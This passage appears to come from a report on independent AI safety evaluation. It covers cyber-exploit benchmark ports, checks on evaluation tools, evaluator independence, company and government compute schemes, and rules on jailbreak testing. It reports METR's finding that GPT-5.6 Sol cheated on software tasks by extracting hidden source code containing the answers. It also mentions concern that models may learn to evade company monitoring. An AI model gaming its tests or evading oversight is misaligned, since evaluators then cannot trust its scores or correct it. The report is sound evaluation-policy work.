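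Epoch AI advises choosing a scaffold according to the question. A standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but measuring the most a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code. An evaluator who wants to know whether GLM-5.3 is more dangerous than GLM-5.2 can use Inspect's basic agent for both. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs the strongest scaffold available, and preferably more than one.

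### CAISI's version of ExploitBench

CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, so evaluators can compare a port with the original. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for each of its 41 V8 bugs. The easiest flag requires running the faulty code, and the hardest requires running arbitrary code on the target. Programs check every flag, so the score doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Lee and Brumley ran each model with and without automatic coaching. With coaching, the model gets a message when it has gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, has used 75% of its turns, or tries to stop early. The table shows the number of bugs on which each model gained some control over memory inside V8's security sandbox in at least one of three runs.

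| Model | Bugs without coaching | Bugs with coaching | Cost per run without coaching | Cost per run with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 13 | 22 | $51.40 | $66.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 16 | 8 | $28.04 | $20.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 12 | 12 | $29.56 | $45.78 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 3 | 3 | $6.49 | $7.27 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 0 | 3 | $5.41 | $7.23 |

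Coaching reversed the ranking of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. With coaching, API failures also ended Gemini's runs early about three times as often, so the coaching messages may not be the only cause of its decline. Lee and Brumley base their main results on the uncoached runs because some models follow such messages and others ignore them, and this difference has little to do with hacking ability.

CAISI adjusted Inspect's agent to match the official version closely and kept a limit of 300 messages. But it ran the test with "AutoNudge on", which appears to mean the coaching was turned on. CAISI's scores are therefore more comparable to the benchmark's secondary results than to its main ones. If coaching affects the new open-weight models as it did GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, it helped them a little or not at all.

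The official leaderboard averages the number of flags per run, on a scale from 0 to 16, as Epoch AI explains. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports 9.90 (62%) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with coaching and 5.51 (34%) for GPT-5.5. CAISI's percentages were 57.2% and 40.7%. The average of the two models is about the same in both sets of results, but the gap between them is 27 points in The Decoder's figures and 16.5 in CAISI's.

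Differences other than the port could explain much of this. CAISI tested versions of the closed models without their external safety filters, which may have raised GPT-5.5's score. The leaderboard result for GPT-5.5 seems to come from a proprietary scaffold. CAISI also divides by the number of flags available, which varies because some flags don't apply to every bug. If the leaderboard gives all 16 flags to any run that achieves arbitrary code execution, as Generality Labs' port does, Mythos Preview would gain the most.

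Every model in CAISI's table faced the same tasks and coaching, so the port works well as a shared tool, and the finding that GLM-5.2 trails the American models is fairly safe. The port's scores are harder to compare with outside results, and setting CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 against a leaderboard entry would be misleading. CAISI's report describes the port in only a few lines, which also limits what outsiders can audit. A version number and a settings file might have explained why GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the UK AISI / CAISI assessment two weeks later.

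### A compromise for a small team

A small team can use canonical tools once, to check its convenient ones. Suppose it wants to run GLM-5.3 on six agent benchmarks.

The team first reproduces a benchmark score that the developer has published, using the same scaffold, prompt and sampling settings. The benchmark should involve tools, as the other five do. If the score is much too low, the team should look for a fault in its host or settings before continuing.

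Next, it runs the same tasks on the same copy of the model with the convenient tool. Let *b* be the number of tasks that the model solves only with the canonical tools, *c* the number it solves only with the convenient tool, and *n* the total:

*gap = (b − c) ÷ n*

*standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n*

With 200 tasks, *b* = 28 and *c* = 12, the gap is 8 points and the standard error is 3.1 points. The convenient tool almost certainly gives lower scores, by between 2 and 14 points. Reading the logs of those 28 tasks may reveal a cause the team can fix, such as a time limit on commands.

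The check would cost about $330 for both passes. This assumes that GLM-5.3 uses 3.6 million tokens per solved task and solves half the tasks, so that each pass takes 360 million tokens. It also assumes the price of 46 cents per million tokens that GLM-5.2 cost on AISI's cyber range. Setting up the official tools for one benchmark instead of six could save nearly five weeks of work, or about $4,600 at the modest salary assumed earlier.

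The team then runs the other five benchmarks with the convenient tool and publishes the gap with the results. The team shouldn't add 8 points to the other scores, because the gap may differ between benchmarks. It should also publish the model version and host, the versions of the framework and scaffold, the full prompts, the sampling and reasoning settings, the limits on tokens, turns and time, and the rules for scoring and failed runs. Generality Labs keeps most of these in a single settings file that others can copy.

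Reproducing a score can still give false reassurance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 73% of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 87% in an identical rerun. The difference was only two tasks, but it was about as large as the differences between scaffolds. With so few tasks, a team could match a published score by luck or miss it despite a correct setup.

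Two faults can also cancel out, for example when a lenient scoring rule makes up for a weak scaffold. Checking which tasks the model solved, as well as how many, will catch some of these cases. A benchmark with leaked answers is a poor choice for the check, because a model that has memorised them may score well even with bad settings.

A tool that works for one model may not work for another. Someone who had compared CAISI's port with the leaderboard using only Mythos Preview would have concluded that the port's scores were about 5 points too low, while someone using only GPT-5.5 would have concluded that they were 6 points too high. A team that plans to rank several models should run the check on at least two, preferably from different developers.

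Safety evaluators may also have no published score to reproduce. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI could check its set-up only against science and mathematics scores. A tool that reproduces those scores could still contain a system prompt that makes the model refuse more often. To check for this, the team can run a sample of the safety tasks in a second scaffold and see whether the refusals change.

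## Company credits, access programmes and independence

An evaluator who chooses the harness, the scaffold and every prompt may still need a company's permission to run the test. Someone else often owns or pays for the GPUs, and a closed model may grade the answers.

### Five parts of independence

How independent an evaluator is depends on who:

- funds the work
- supplies the compute
- chooses the method
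- can cut off access
- can delay or edit the publication

An evaluator can be free in some of these ways and not in others. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little need for free credits. But when it tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Agarwal, whose audit of Kimi K3 appears in an earlier section, chose his own method and published without Moonshot's consent, but OpenAI revoked his access to the model that graded some of the answers.

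The choice of scoring method can change a result substantially, so a developer who controls it could pick whichever figure suits them. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its software tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time if those attempts counted as failures, and tasks of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It published both figures and considered neither reliable.

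A company with the right to edit reports can hide a bad result. A company that can cut off access can influence testing even if it never does so, because an evaluator who fears losing an account may skip the tests most likely to cause trouble. Readers of the report would not know that those tests were left out. Funders with no say over publication can still influence which models get tested.

### How dependence can return through compute

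Publishing the weights might seem to free evaluators from all this. The argument that it doesn't has three premises:

1. Once the weights are public, the developer can't refuse an evaluator a copy.
2. The largest models need more GPUs than most evaluators own, so somebody else has to supply the machines.
3. Suppliers have their own commercial interests, and terms of use that let them refuse or withdraw service.

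An evaluator who no longer depends on the developer may therefore depend on a supplier.

A developer can refuse evaluators access to a model before release, but not once the weights are public. The licence can still restrict what evaluators may do with their copy, as Thinking Machines Lab's does for its Inkling models.

How much evaluators rely on other people's machines depends on the model they are testing. A university may well own the single H100 needed to run gpt-oss-120b, but few universities own the eight B300s needed to run Kimi K3.

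Suppliers have different interests in what evaluators find. Google rents out GPUs and sells its own Gemini models, so it would lose little if an evaluator found that Kimi K3 was dangerous. A host that earns money from Kimi K3 would lose more. Nvidia sells GPUs to both kinds of company and makes its own Nemotron language models.

The argument shows only that suppliers could interfere, but in Agarwal's case one did withdraw service over the content of a safety test. That supplier, however, was OpenAI, which provided the grader. Moonshot and Together, which ran Kimi K3 for him, did not cut him off.

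### When an evaluator can change supplier

The main reply is that if one company turns an evaluator away, the evaluator can go to a competitor, because anyone can host public weights. Evaluators of closed models don't have this option, because nobody can offer those models without the developer's agreement.

The table shows how well this reply holds for different tests, using the hardware estimates from earlier sections.

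| Test | Machines needed | Changing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting gpt-oss-120b | One H100 | Easy |
| Full fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B | One node of eight H100s | Easy, except in a shortage |
| Private test of GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | One node of eight H200s | Usually possible |
| Prompting Kimi K3 | A hosted API | Easy, but the new host needs checking |
| Adapter fine-tuning of Kimi K3.1 Pro | One to three B300 nodes, or a service such as Tinker | Hard |
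| Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Twenty B300 nodes | Very hard |

Evaluators running prompt tests can switch hosts even for the largest popular models, such as Kimi K3, which more than 15 hosts offer. But hosts run different copies of a model, so an evaluator who has to switch halfway through a test can't simply combine the results from the two hosts.

The reply is least convincing for tests that modify the largest models. Twenty B300 nodes contain 160 GPUs, and during the March 2026 shortage even 64 older GPUs were hard to find. Evaluators who use managed services such as Tinker don't have to find GPUs themselves, but they have fewer models to choose from.

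Competition also helps only evaluators who can pay. If a company withdraws free credits from a doctoral student, fifteen rival hosts charging the market price would help little. Evaluators who most need donated compute therefore have the most to lose by offending the donor.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google offer

OpenAI and Anthropic give evaluators credits for closed models, which evaluators can use for comparison or to grade answers. The companies don't provide GPUs for running open-weight models.

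OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after 12 months. OpenAI reopened applications in February 2025 and says it particularly wants to help researchers with little money. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the program to people at universities or other research organisations and to nonprofits that do research. The credits don't raise the account's rate limits, so researchers who need higher limits have to request them separately.

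Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the External Researcher Access Program, for work on AI safety and alignment. It covers Anthropic's public models but not experimental ones. Anthropic reviews applications monthly and receives thousands each month, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* The company's larger AI for Science programme gives up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic says any researcher may apply, but the programme funds scientific research, so a safety evaluation would have to qualify as that.

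Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports on a bigger OpenAI scheme for scientists, which will give 100,000 academics free use of advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, through 2027. Each can invite four collaborators. Free access might help an evaluator write code or analyse results, but it is separate from the API credits that would pay for large numbers of automated requests.

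Nvidia and Google offer computing that can run open-weight models. Nvidia's *Call for Proposals*, issued in March 2026, offers up to 30,000 H100-hours and two small DGX Spark computers for research on AI inference, agents and related software. Google's *Application guidelines* describe credits for its cloud services, and its *FAQ* covers the TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers the company's own AI chips (TPUs).

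| Programme | Amount | Who can apply | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | API credits | AI safety and alignment researchers | Monthly review |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Any researcher with a scientific project | Open to applications |
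| Nvidia Academic Grant Program | Up to 30,000 H100-hours and two DGX Sparks | Full-time faculty at universities that train doctoral students | One proposal per quarter, one award per year |
| Google Cloud research credits | Up to $5,000 once for faculty and postdocs, $1,000 a year for doctoral students | Academic researchers above master's level | Rolling, 6–8 weeks |
| Google TPU Research Cloud | Temporary free use of TPUs | Anyone | Rolling |

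Volunteers without a university or research organisation can apply for very little of this support. Nvidia's grant also excludes nonprofits such as METR unless a faculty member leads the project, and postdocs and graduate students need a faculty member to submit the proposal for them.

### What the grants would pay for

OpenAI's largest grant, $1,000, is more than enough for evaluations that use short questions. Repeating all ten of Chun and Elkins' experiments would cost about $65, so the grant could pay for them fifteen times. It covers much less work with agents. The median cost of running one agent on one of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks was about $800, and grading one model's attempts at PaperBench with OpenAI's o3-mini cost $1,320.

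Google's $5,000 in credits would rent the eight-B300 node that runs Kimi K3 for about 57 hours at the late-November price. The $1,000 for a doctoral student would last about 11.5 hours. Both estimates are probably too high, because they use an index of neocloud prices and big cloud providers often charge more. In an older presentation, Google describes the credits as seed funding and "Not designed to fully fund research".

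Nvidia's grant is much larger. At $2.95 an hour, 30,000 H100-hours would cost $88,500. That would be enough GPU time for at least 89 full passes of RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering test, or to fully fine-tune many small models.

However, a recipient can use at most eight GPUs at once, and the hours expire after six months. To use all the hours, a recipient would have to keep eight GPUs busy for 156 days, or about 86% of that period. Eight H100s can hold less than half of Kimi K3's weights. Nvidia offers H100-hours "or equivalent", so a recipient might be able to use newer GPUs with more memory instead. An evaluator would have to agree this with Nvidia before planning a test of Kimi K3.

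Many grants also arrive too late. Someone who applied to OpenAI when Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026 would have waited for the September review and received the credits in October or November. By then, Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Google grant might have arrived in September, in time to test Kimi K3 but well after people had begun downloading it. An evaluator who wants to test new models quickly should apply before knowing which model will need testing, if the programme accepts such a general proposal.

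### Conditions on the money

Nvidia's conditions affect a project's method. Projects that use AI models must include Nvidia's own, such as Nemotron, "wherever possible", and other projects must make extensive use of Nvidia software. A university group that wanted to compare the safety of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking might have to add a Nemotron model. The group would then be testing a product of the company that supplied its GPUs, though this needn't bias the comparison and the extra model could make it more useful.

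Nvidia's publication terms are less demanding. In its call, Nvidia asks recipients to acknowledge its support and report any publications, and warns that failure to report will influence future awards. It doesn't ask them to get approval before publishing. It also lists jailbreaking and prompt injection among the subjects it will support, so it is willing to fund at least some adversarial work.

Google requires users of its TPUs to share their research publicly, give the company feedback and follow its AI Principles. The duty to publish protects against a sponsor that wants to bury a result. It could be awkward for an evaluator who finds a way to make a model produce dangerous material, because a responsible account might leave out the details. Google accepts blog posts and "other means" of sharing results, which should allow the evaluator to publish a summary that omits the method.

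In an older version of its cloud credit guidelines, Google reserved the right to revoke awards and change the qualifying criteria at any time. Evaluators who rely on such credits can avoid losing results and logs by exporting them as the work proceeds.

None of this shows that a sponsor has influenced a safety result. The risk of influence is greatest when one company pays for a project, supplies its only suitable machines and decides whether to renew the grant. Evaluators could reduce that risk cheaply by using Nvidia's GPUs for the main experiment and paying another supplier for the computing power to repeat a small part of it.

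### Rules against adversarial testing

An evaluator may break a provider's rules just by running a safeguard test properly.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from deliberately getting around Claude's safeguards, including by jailbreaking, without the company's prior authorisation. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow or suspend their access. The policy still applies to people who use Claude through a cloud provider or open a second account after a ban.

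These rules can affect evaluations of open-weight models too. If an evaluator uses Claude to write jailbreaks for Kimi K3 and sends them to Moonshot's API, the test could fall under the policy's ban on circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", even though Claude isn't the target. Evaluators also need permission to fine-tune another model on examples written by Claude, because the policy restricts training AI models on its outputs.

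Anthropic's policy makes exceptions for security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test, and certain users can apply for relaxed safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. But its most capable generally available models, called Fable, still block professional biology queries, and Anthropic limits biology and chemistry researchers in its science programme to the less capable Opus models. As a result, the best closed model may refuse when an evaluator asks it to grade detailed biology answers.

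OpenAI's research credits don't exempt recipients from its usage policies either, even if they are studying safety. Those who believe OpenAI suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre. The programme's FAQ includes an entry for researchers who think their work got them banned, but no information on how often this happens or how many appeals succeed.

An evaluator can avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic for grading by running an open-weight grader on rented or owned GPUs. This grader may agree less with human experts than the companies' models do, so the evaluator should first compare its grades with the experts' on a sample of answers. Keeping a second grader ready prevents an account suspension from stopping the whole project.

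### Protecting good-faith researchers

A Stanford HAI policy brief warns that researchers acting in good faith can break company rules and lose their accounts. It draws on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which Longpre and colleagues call on AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules of conduct, and not to suspend their accounts for the research.

The hard part is deciding who is acting in good faith. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, but a company that asks for proof in advance can choose its own critics. To show how that power might be limited, the brief compares companies on whether they alone decide which research to protect, whether they explain suspensions and allow appeals, and whether anyone independent reviews access requests. The comparison covers models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so it is too old to describe current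 rules.

For an open-weight model, the developer's promise could cover the licence and the developer's own API, but it would not stop a cloud provider from closing an account used to train a model on harmful examples, or OpenAI from revoking access to a grader. An evaluator planning such a test needs written permission from every company whose service it will use, or enough hardware to run the test without those services.

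Hosts have good reason to make a similar promise. Evaluators can already run prompt tests on another host, so banning safety research mostly sends the work to a competitor. A host that offers fine-tuning takes a greater risk, because its machines could produce a dangerous model, and it might reasonably ask evaluators to keep the modified weights on its servers and delete them afterwards.

### Closed models and embedded evaluators

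Testers of closed models have far fewer alternatives if a company restricts their access. In July 2026, some told Axios that companies were giving them days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Researchers often had to share one rate-limited API connection with other testers, and hit its limits before they could finish a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."

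METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a cooperative developer can provide. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, and told METR about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

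OpenAI has described outside assessments more confidently, saying in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that they help to validate safety claims and increase transparency. METR's account supports the point about validation better than the one about transparency.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies with access like an employee's. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton responded with conditions for making such arrangements credible, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

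Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started work inside the company. Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied the six-person team with equipment and office space.

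The first results arrived three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

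METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than leaving readers unaware of what is missing, but they still can't check METR's reasoning against evidence they haven't seen. Another evaluator can't repeat the work without Anthropic's permission.

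OpenAI announced its own scheme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the participating organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

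Embedded evaluators can learn things that public weights don't reveal. A group that downloads Kimi K3 can examine every parameter, but it won't see Moonshot's internal incident reports, training data or unpublished safety tests. METR argues that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether models are merely learning to evade its monitoring.

Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat a test of downloaded weights. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

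Open weights also let evaluators keep their tests private, because they can run the downloaded model on a private server. In *Position*, a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne say that OpenAI's closed model o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, partly to keep the fully held-out version secret.

### What the EU Code of Practice adds

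Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information about them and time to test them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice. The Code says only that appropriate access may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. A separate standard, AEF-1, is hardly more exact, requiring "sufficient technical access" for the system under test.

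Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to match the Code's wording:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (state of the art) | Grey-box: also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
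| AL3 (more innovative) | White-box: examine all internal values and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Models whose release depends on the result |

This is their interpretation, and the EU has not adopted it as the Code's official meaning. They also treat the time allowed as a separate factor. In the cases they reviewed, it ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

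Deeper access can also make tests cheaper. An evaluator who sees the probabilities of the possible answers doesn't have to ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model will choose each one. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but a long agent task has too many possible paths for a few probabilities to replace repeated runs.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders with deeper access could leak trade secrets or learn how to bypass safeguards, and that developers' staff have to spend time supervising them. They suggest remedies common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure document rooms. Once a model's weights are public, the developer has much less reason to limit access to the model, because anybody can already study and modify it. The developer may still have good reasons to protect its training data and unpublished methods.

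For an open-weight model, the Code's provisions on information could therefore matter more than those on model access. A developer that disclosed its test results, including failed attempts to remove safeguards, could save evaluators from paying to repeat the tests. If it also disclosed which dangerous material it had tried to filter out of the training data, evaluators could choose their fine-tuning examples accordingly.

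Access before release is also more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because publishing the weights is irreversible. Twenty business days of private access to Kimi K3 would have let evaluators try adapter fine-tuning while Moonshot could still delay publication.

The Code is least helpful for getting computing hardware, because its commitments apply to developers that have signed it, not to cloud providers or independent hosts. A group with $500 can only send prompts to a hosted copy of Kimi K3, which is black-box access even though the weights are public. For such a group, "appropriate" access would have to include GPU time, or a hosted copy that exposes the model's internals and permits fine-tuning.

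## Public and charitable funding for evaluation compute

Several governments give researchers free GPU time on public supercomputers or through commercial cloud credits. They created these schemes for scientists and small companies, but many safety evaluators can also apply.

### The American, British and European schemes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States access to computing contributed by federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the NAIRR pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. NSF is now setting up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

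*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists what the pilot offered in January 2026. Its best publicly funded GPUs were about 1,360 H100s and closely related Grace Hopper chips, spread over five systems. Microsoft's cloud was also available, but Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused theirs. The pilot's suggested uses include testing existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust". A decision on a full request can take three months, and set-up takes another one to three weeks. The pilot reviews smaller start-up requests within two weeks.

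Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Evaluators would normally apply through its Gateway route, which gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. UKRI, the national research funder, sets out the rules in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. It allocates computing time every two weeks, partly by lottery, and expects successful applicants to have access about a month after applying. Its 2025 guidance named charities and nonprofits among the eligible organisations.

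In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking allocates time on supercomputers funded by the EU and participating countries. Its "AI Factories" are centres built around these machines, and they also offer technical help. Small companies get the fastest service, with approval promised within four working days under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Scientists and public bodies apply through a separate call with a deadline about every two months.

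| Route | Who may apply | Size of award | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, full request | Organisations in the US | Set case by case, for up to 12 months | Up to 3 months, then 1–3 weeks of set-up |
| NAIRR, start-up | Organisations in the US | Capped; one system for up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks |
| AIRR Gateway | Organisations in the UK | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | About 1 month |
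| AIRR Rapid Access | Small and medium UK businesses developing AI products | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Rolling |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Scientists and public bodies in eligible countries | 20,000–90,000 node-hours over 6 months | Up to 1 month after a deadline |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small companies and startups | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |

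At the late-November price of an H100, a full Gateway award is worth about $29,500. That is far more than OpenAI's $1,000 in research credits, and the evaluator can use it on any model that fits on the machine.

Some American states have their own schemes. Empire AI runs a shared computing centre in Buffalo for researchers at its member institutions in New York. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provided for a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027, but made the work depend on separate funding.

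Charities fund compute by lending access to hardware or by giving cash. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has lent safety researchers time on a cluster of Nvidia A100s, which are older than the H100. Foundations such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have paid for compute as part of cash grants for safety research. Cash is more useful to an evaluator who needs a particular machine, because they can rent it from any provider that has one available.

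### Could a team have tested Kimi K3 in time?

Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Suppose a team had wanted to run the model within two weeks, by 10 August.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, but each node has only four, with 96 GB of memory each, according to *System Specifications* from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine. Five nodes could hold the 1,561 GB of weights, but the even split described earlier requires 16 or 32 GPUs. Sixteen GPUs have 1,536 GB in total, which is 25 GB too little, so the team would need 32 GPUs, or eight nodes. Running them continuously would use up its 10,000 GPU-hours in 13 days.

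According to BriCS's *Job scheduling*, ordinary jobs on Isambard-AI can run for at most 24 hours, so the team would have to save its progress, queue for eight nodes and reload the model every day. A separate pool for short, interactive work allows at most 16 GPUs, too few to hold the model. Isambard-AI also uses ARM processors, so software packaged for ordinary servers won't run without changes.

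Zenith suits Kimi K3 much better. Each node has eight AMD MI355X GPUs with 288 GiB of memory each, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, and vLLM supports Kimi K3 on that kind of node. One Gateway award would run a node for 52 days. But Zenith only entered early access in August, and UKRI did not add it to the Gateway route until 15 October, 80 days after Moonshot published the weights. A team could use Zenith for the next model of this size.

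Even with Zenith available, the month's wait would have been too long. If the team had applied on 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it could have expected access around 16 August. NAIRR might have answered a start-up request by 10 August, but the team would probably have needed set-up time as well. Two of NAIRR's five H100-class systems have only 80 GPUs each, so the model would have used 40% of either system.

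The scientific route in Europe would have been slower still. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists deadlines on 30 June and 1 September 2026, so a team that applied in late July might have waited until October. A small company could have had Fast Lane approval by 31 July but would still have needed to find a suitable machine. The GPUs in Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, two of the large European systems, have 64 GB each, while the weights and cache of Kimi K3 took about 67 GB per GPU on Hyperstack's 32 GPUs.

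As with company credits, a team can avoid the wait by applying in advance. NAIRR's full awards are best for this because they last up to 12 months, although Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to apply only when they are ready to start at once. AIRR's Gateway awards are less suitable because the hours expire after three months and the team can't postpone the start once it has an award. UKRI also gives priority to people who haven't used AIRR before, so a team that applied every quarter would lose that priority after its first award.

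### Hazardous tests and foreign applicants

Public machines also have terms of use. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI forbid sending malicious software and using the machine for "illegal or immoral purposes", and they let the university halt any program that threatens its interests or the system. They have no explicit rule about testing a model for dangerous abilities. An agent that writes working exploits inside a sealed test network could look like a breach to an administrator who didn't know about the project. Because the terms tie use of the machine to the project description, the team should describe the test fully there and ask for written confirmation that it is acceptable.

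The terms also require researchers to make useful results public. A team that expects hazardous findings should settle beforehand whether a summary will satisfy this rule. Google has a similar requirement for researchers who use its TPUs, and NAIRR has one for research products.

Most of these schemes restrict access more by location than by citizenship. Every NAIRR user must work through an organisation physically based in the United States, but only a few NAIRR systems require American citizenship. AIRR applicants need a British organisation. UK rules also restrict use by nationals of certain countries, according to the Bristol terms. EuroHPC JU opens its share of the systems acquired before 2020 to applicants from 44 countries and territories, including the UK but not the United States. A British university can therefore apply to both AIRR and EuroHPC JU. A university in Brazil, India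 or Kenya would need a partner in an eligible country, and a volunteer with only a personal email address can't apply to NAIRR or AIRR.

### How governments could set compute aside for evaluators

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says in its *Recommendations* that the government should support outside research on the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models. One option it suggests is giving this research priority in compute programmes like NAIRR, which was still a proposal at the time. It doesn't specify how much capacity evaluators should get or how soon.

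A compute reserve for evaluators need not leave GPUs idle between model releases. In a call for larger projects, UKRI keeps the right to pause users' access to AIRR for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". If it counted the release of a very capable open-weight model as one of these, evaluators could start within days. Running Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs for two weeks would use about 0.6% of Isambard-AI's GPUs over that period. Other researchers would lose that time, and someone would have to decide which models justify the interruption. A rule fixed in advance, such as a minimum score on a public benchmark, would be harder to influence than a decision made after each release.

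Vouchers for commercial clouds would let evaluators rent the node they need instead of adapting to whatever a supercomputer has. Vouchers specifically for evaluators are a design option, but Britain has tried something close. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium businesses up to £400,000 each in cloud credit. Even if a pound bought only one dollar, £400,000 would rent the eight-B300 node for 27 weeks at late-November prices. Applications were open for one week and closed on 24 July, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Evaluators would need to have their vouchers before a model came out.

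However, vouchers only help when GPUs are available to rent. In March 2026, when on-demand capacity had sold out, holders would have been unable to use their credit. A government could address this by buying a small amount of guaranteed capacity under a long contract and lending it to other researchers between model releases.

Another design option is a reference endpoint, a hosted API on which a public body would run each major open-weight model exactly as its developer specified. The public body would publish the version and settings, add no filters and announce every change. The endpoint could also expose the model's internal values, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for some older models.

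Running one eight-B300 node all year would cost about $762,000 at late-November prices, and a service that kept five models of Kimi K3's size available would cost about $3.8 million, excluding staff. At the earlier estimate of 970 tokens per second per node, comparing 250 short answers from a host with stored reference answers would take about two minutes, so one node could support more than 600 of these checks a day. The longest possible run of Moonshot's AIME check, at 94 million tokens, would occupy the node for 27 hours. The service would therefore be most useful for checking commercial hosts, which could then run the long tests.

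Everyone using the service would depend on the public body getting the set-up right, so a second institute could run the same checks on its own copy before the service opened. An unfiltered model on a government server would also attract people who wanted free help with crime. The operator would therefore have to limit access to approved evaluators, which again raises the problem of who approves them.

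The last design option is a neutral body that collects money from developers, chooses the evaluators itself and publishes their reports. This could work well for large companies that want access to a market. It would be harder to apply to a university that gives away a small model, or to a foreign company that publishes its weights and has no local business. An exemption for small models would deal with the university, and the body could charge the cloud providers that earn money from hosting the foreign company's model.

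### Is a subsidy justified?
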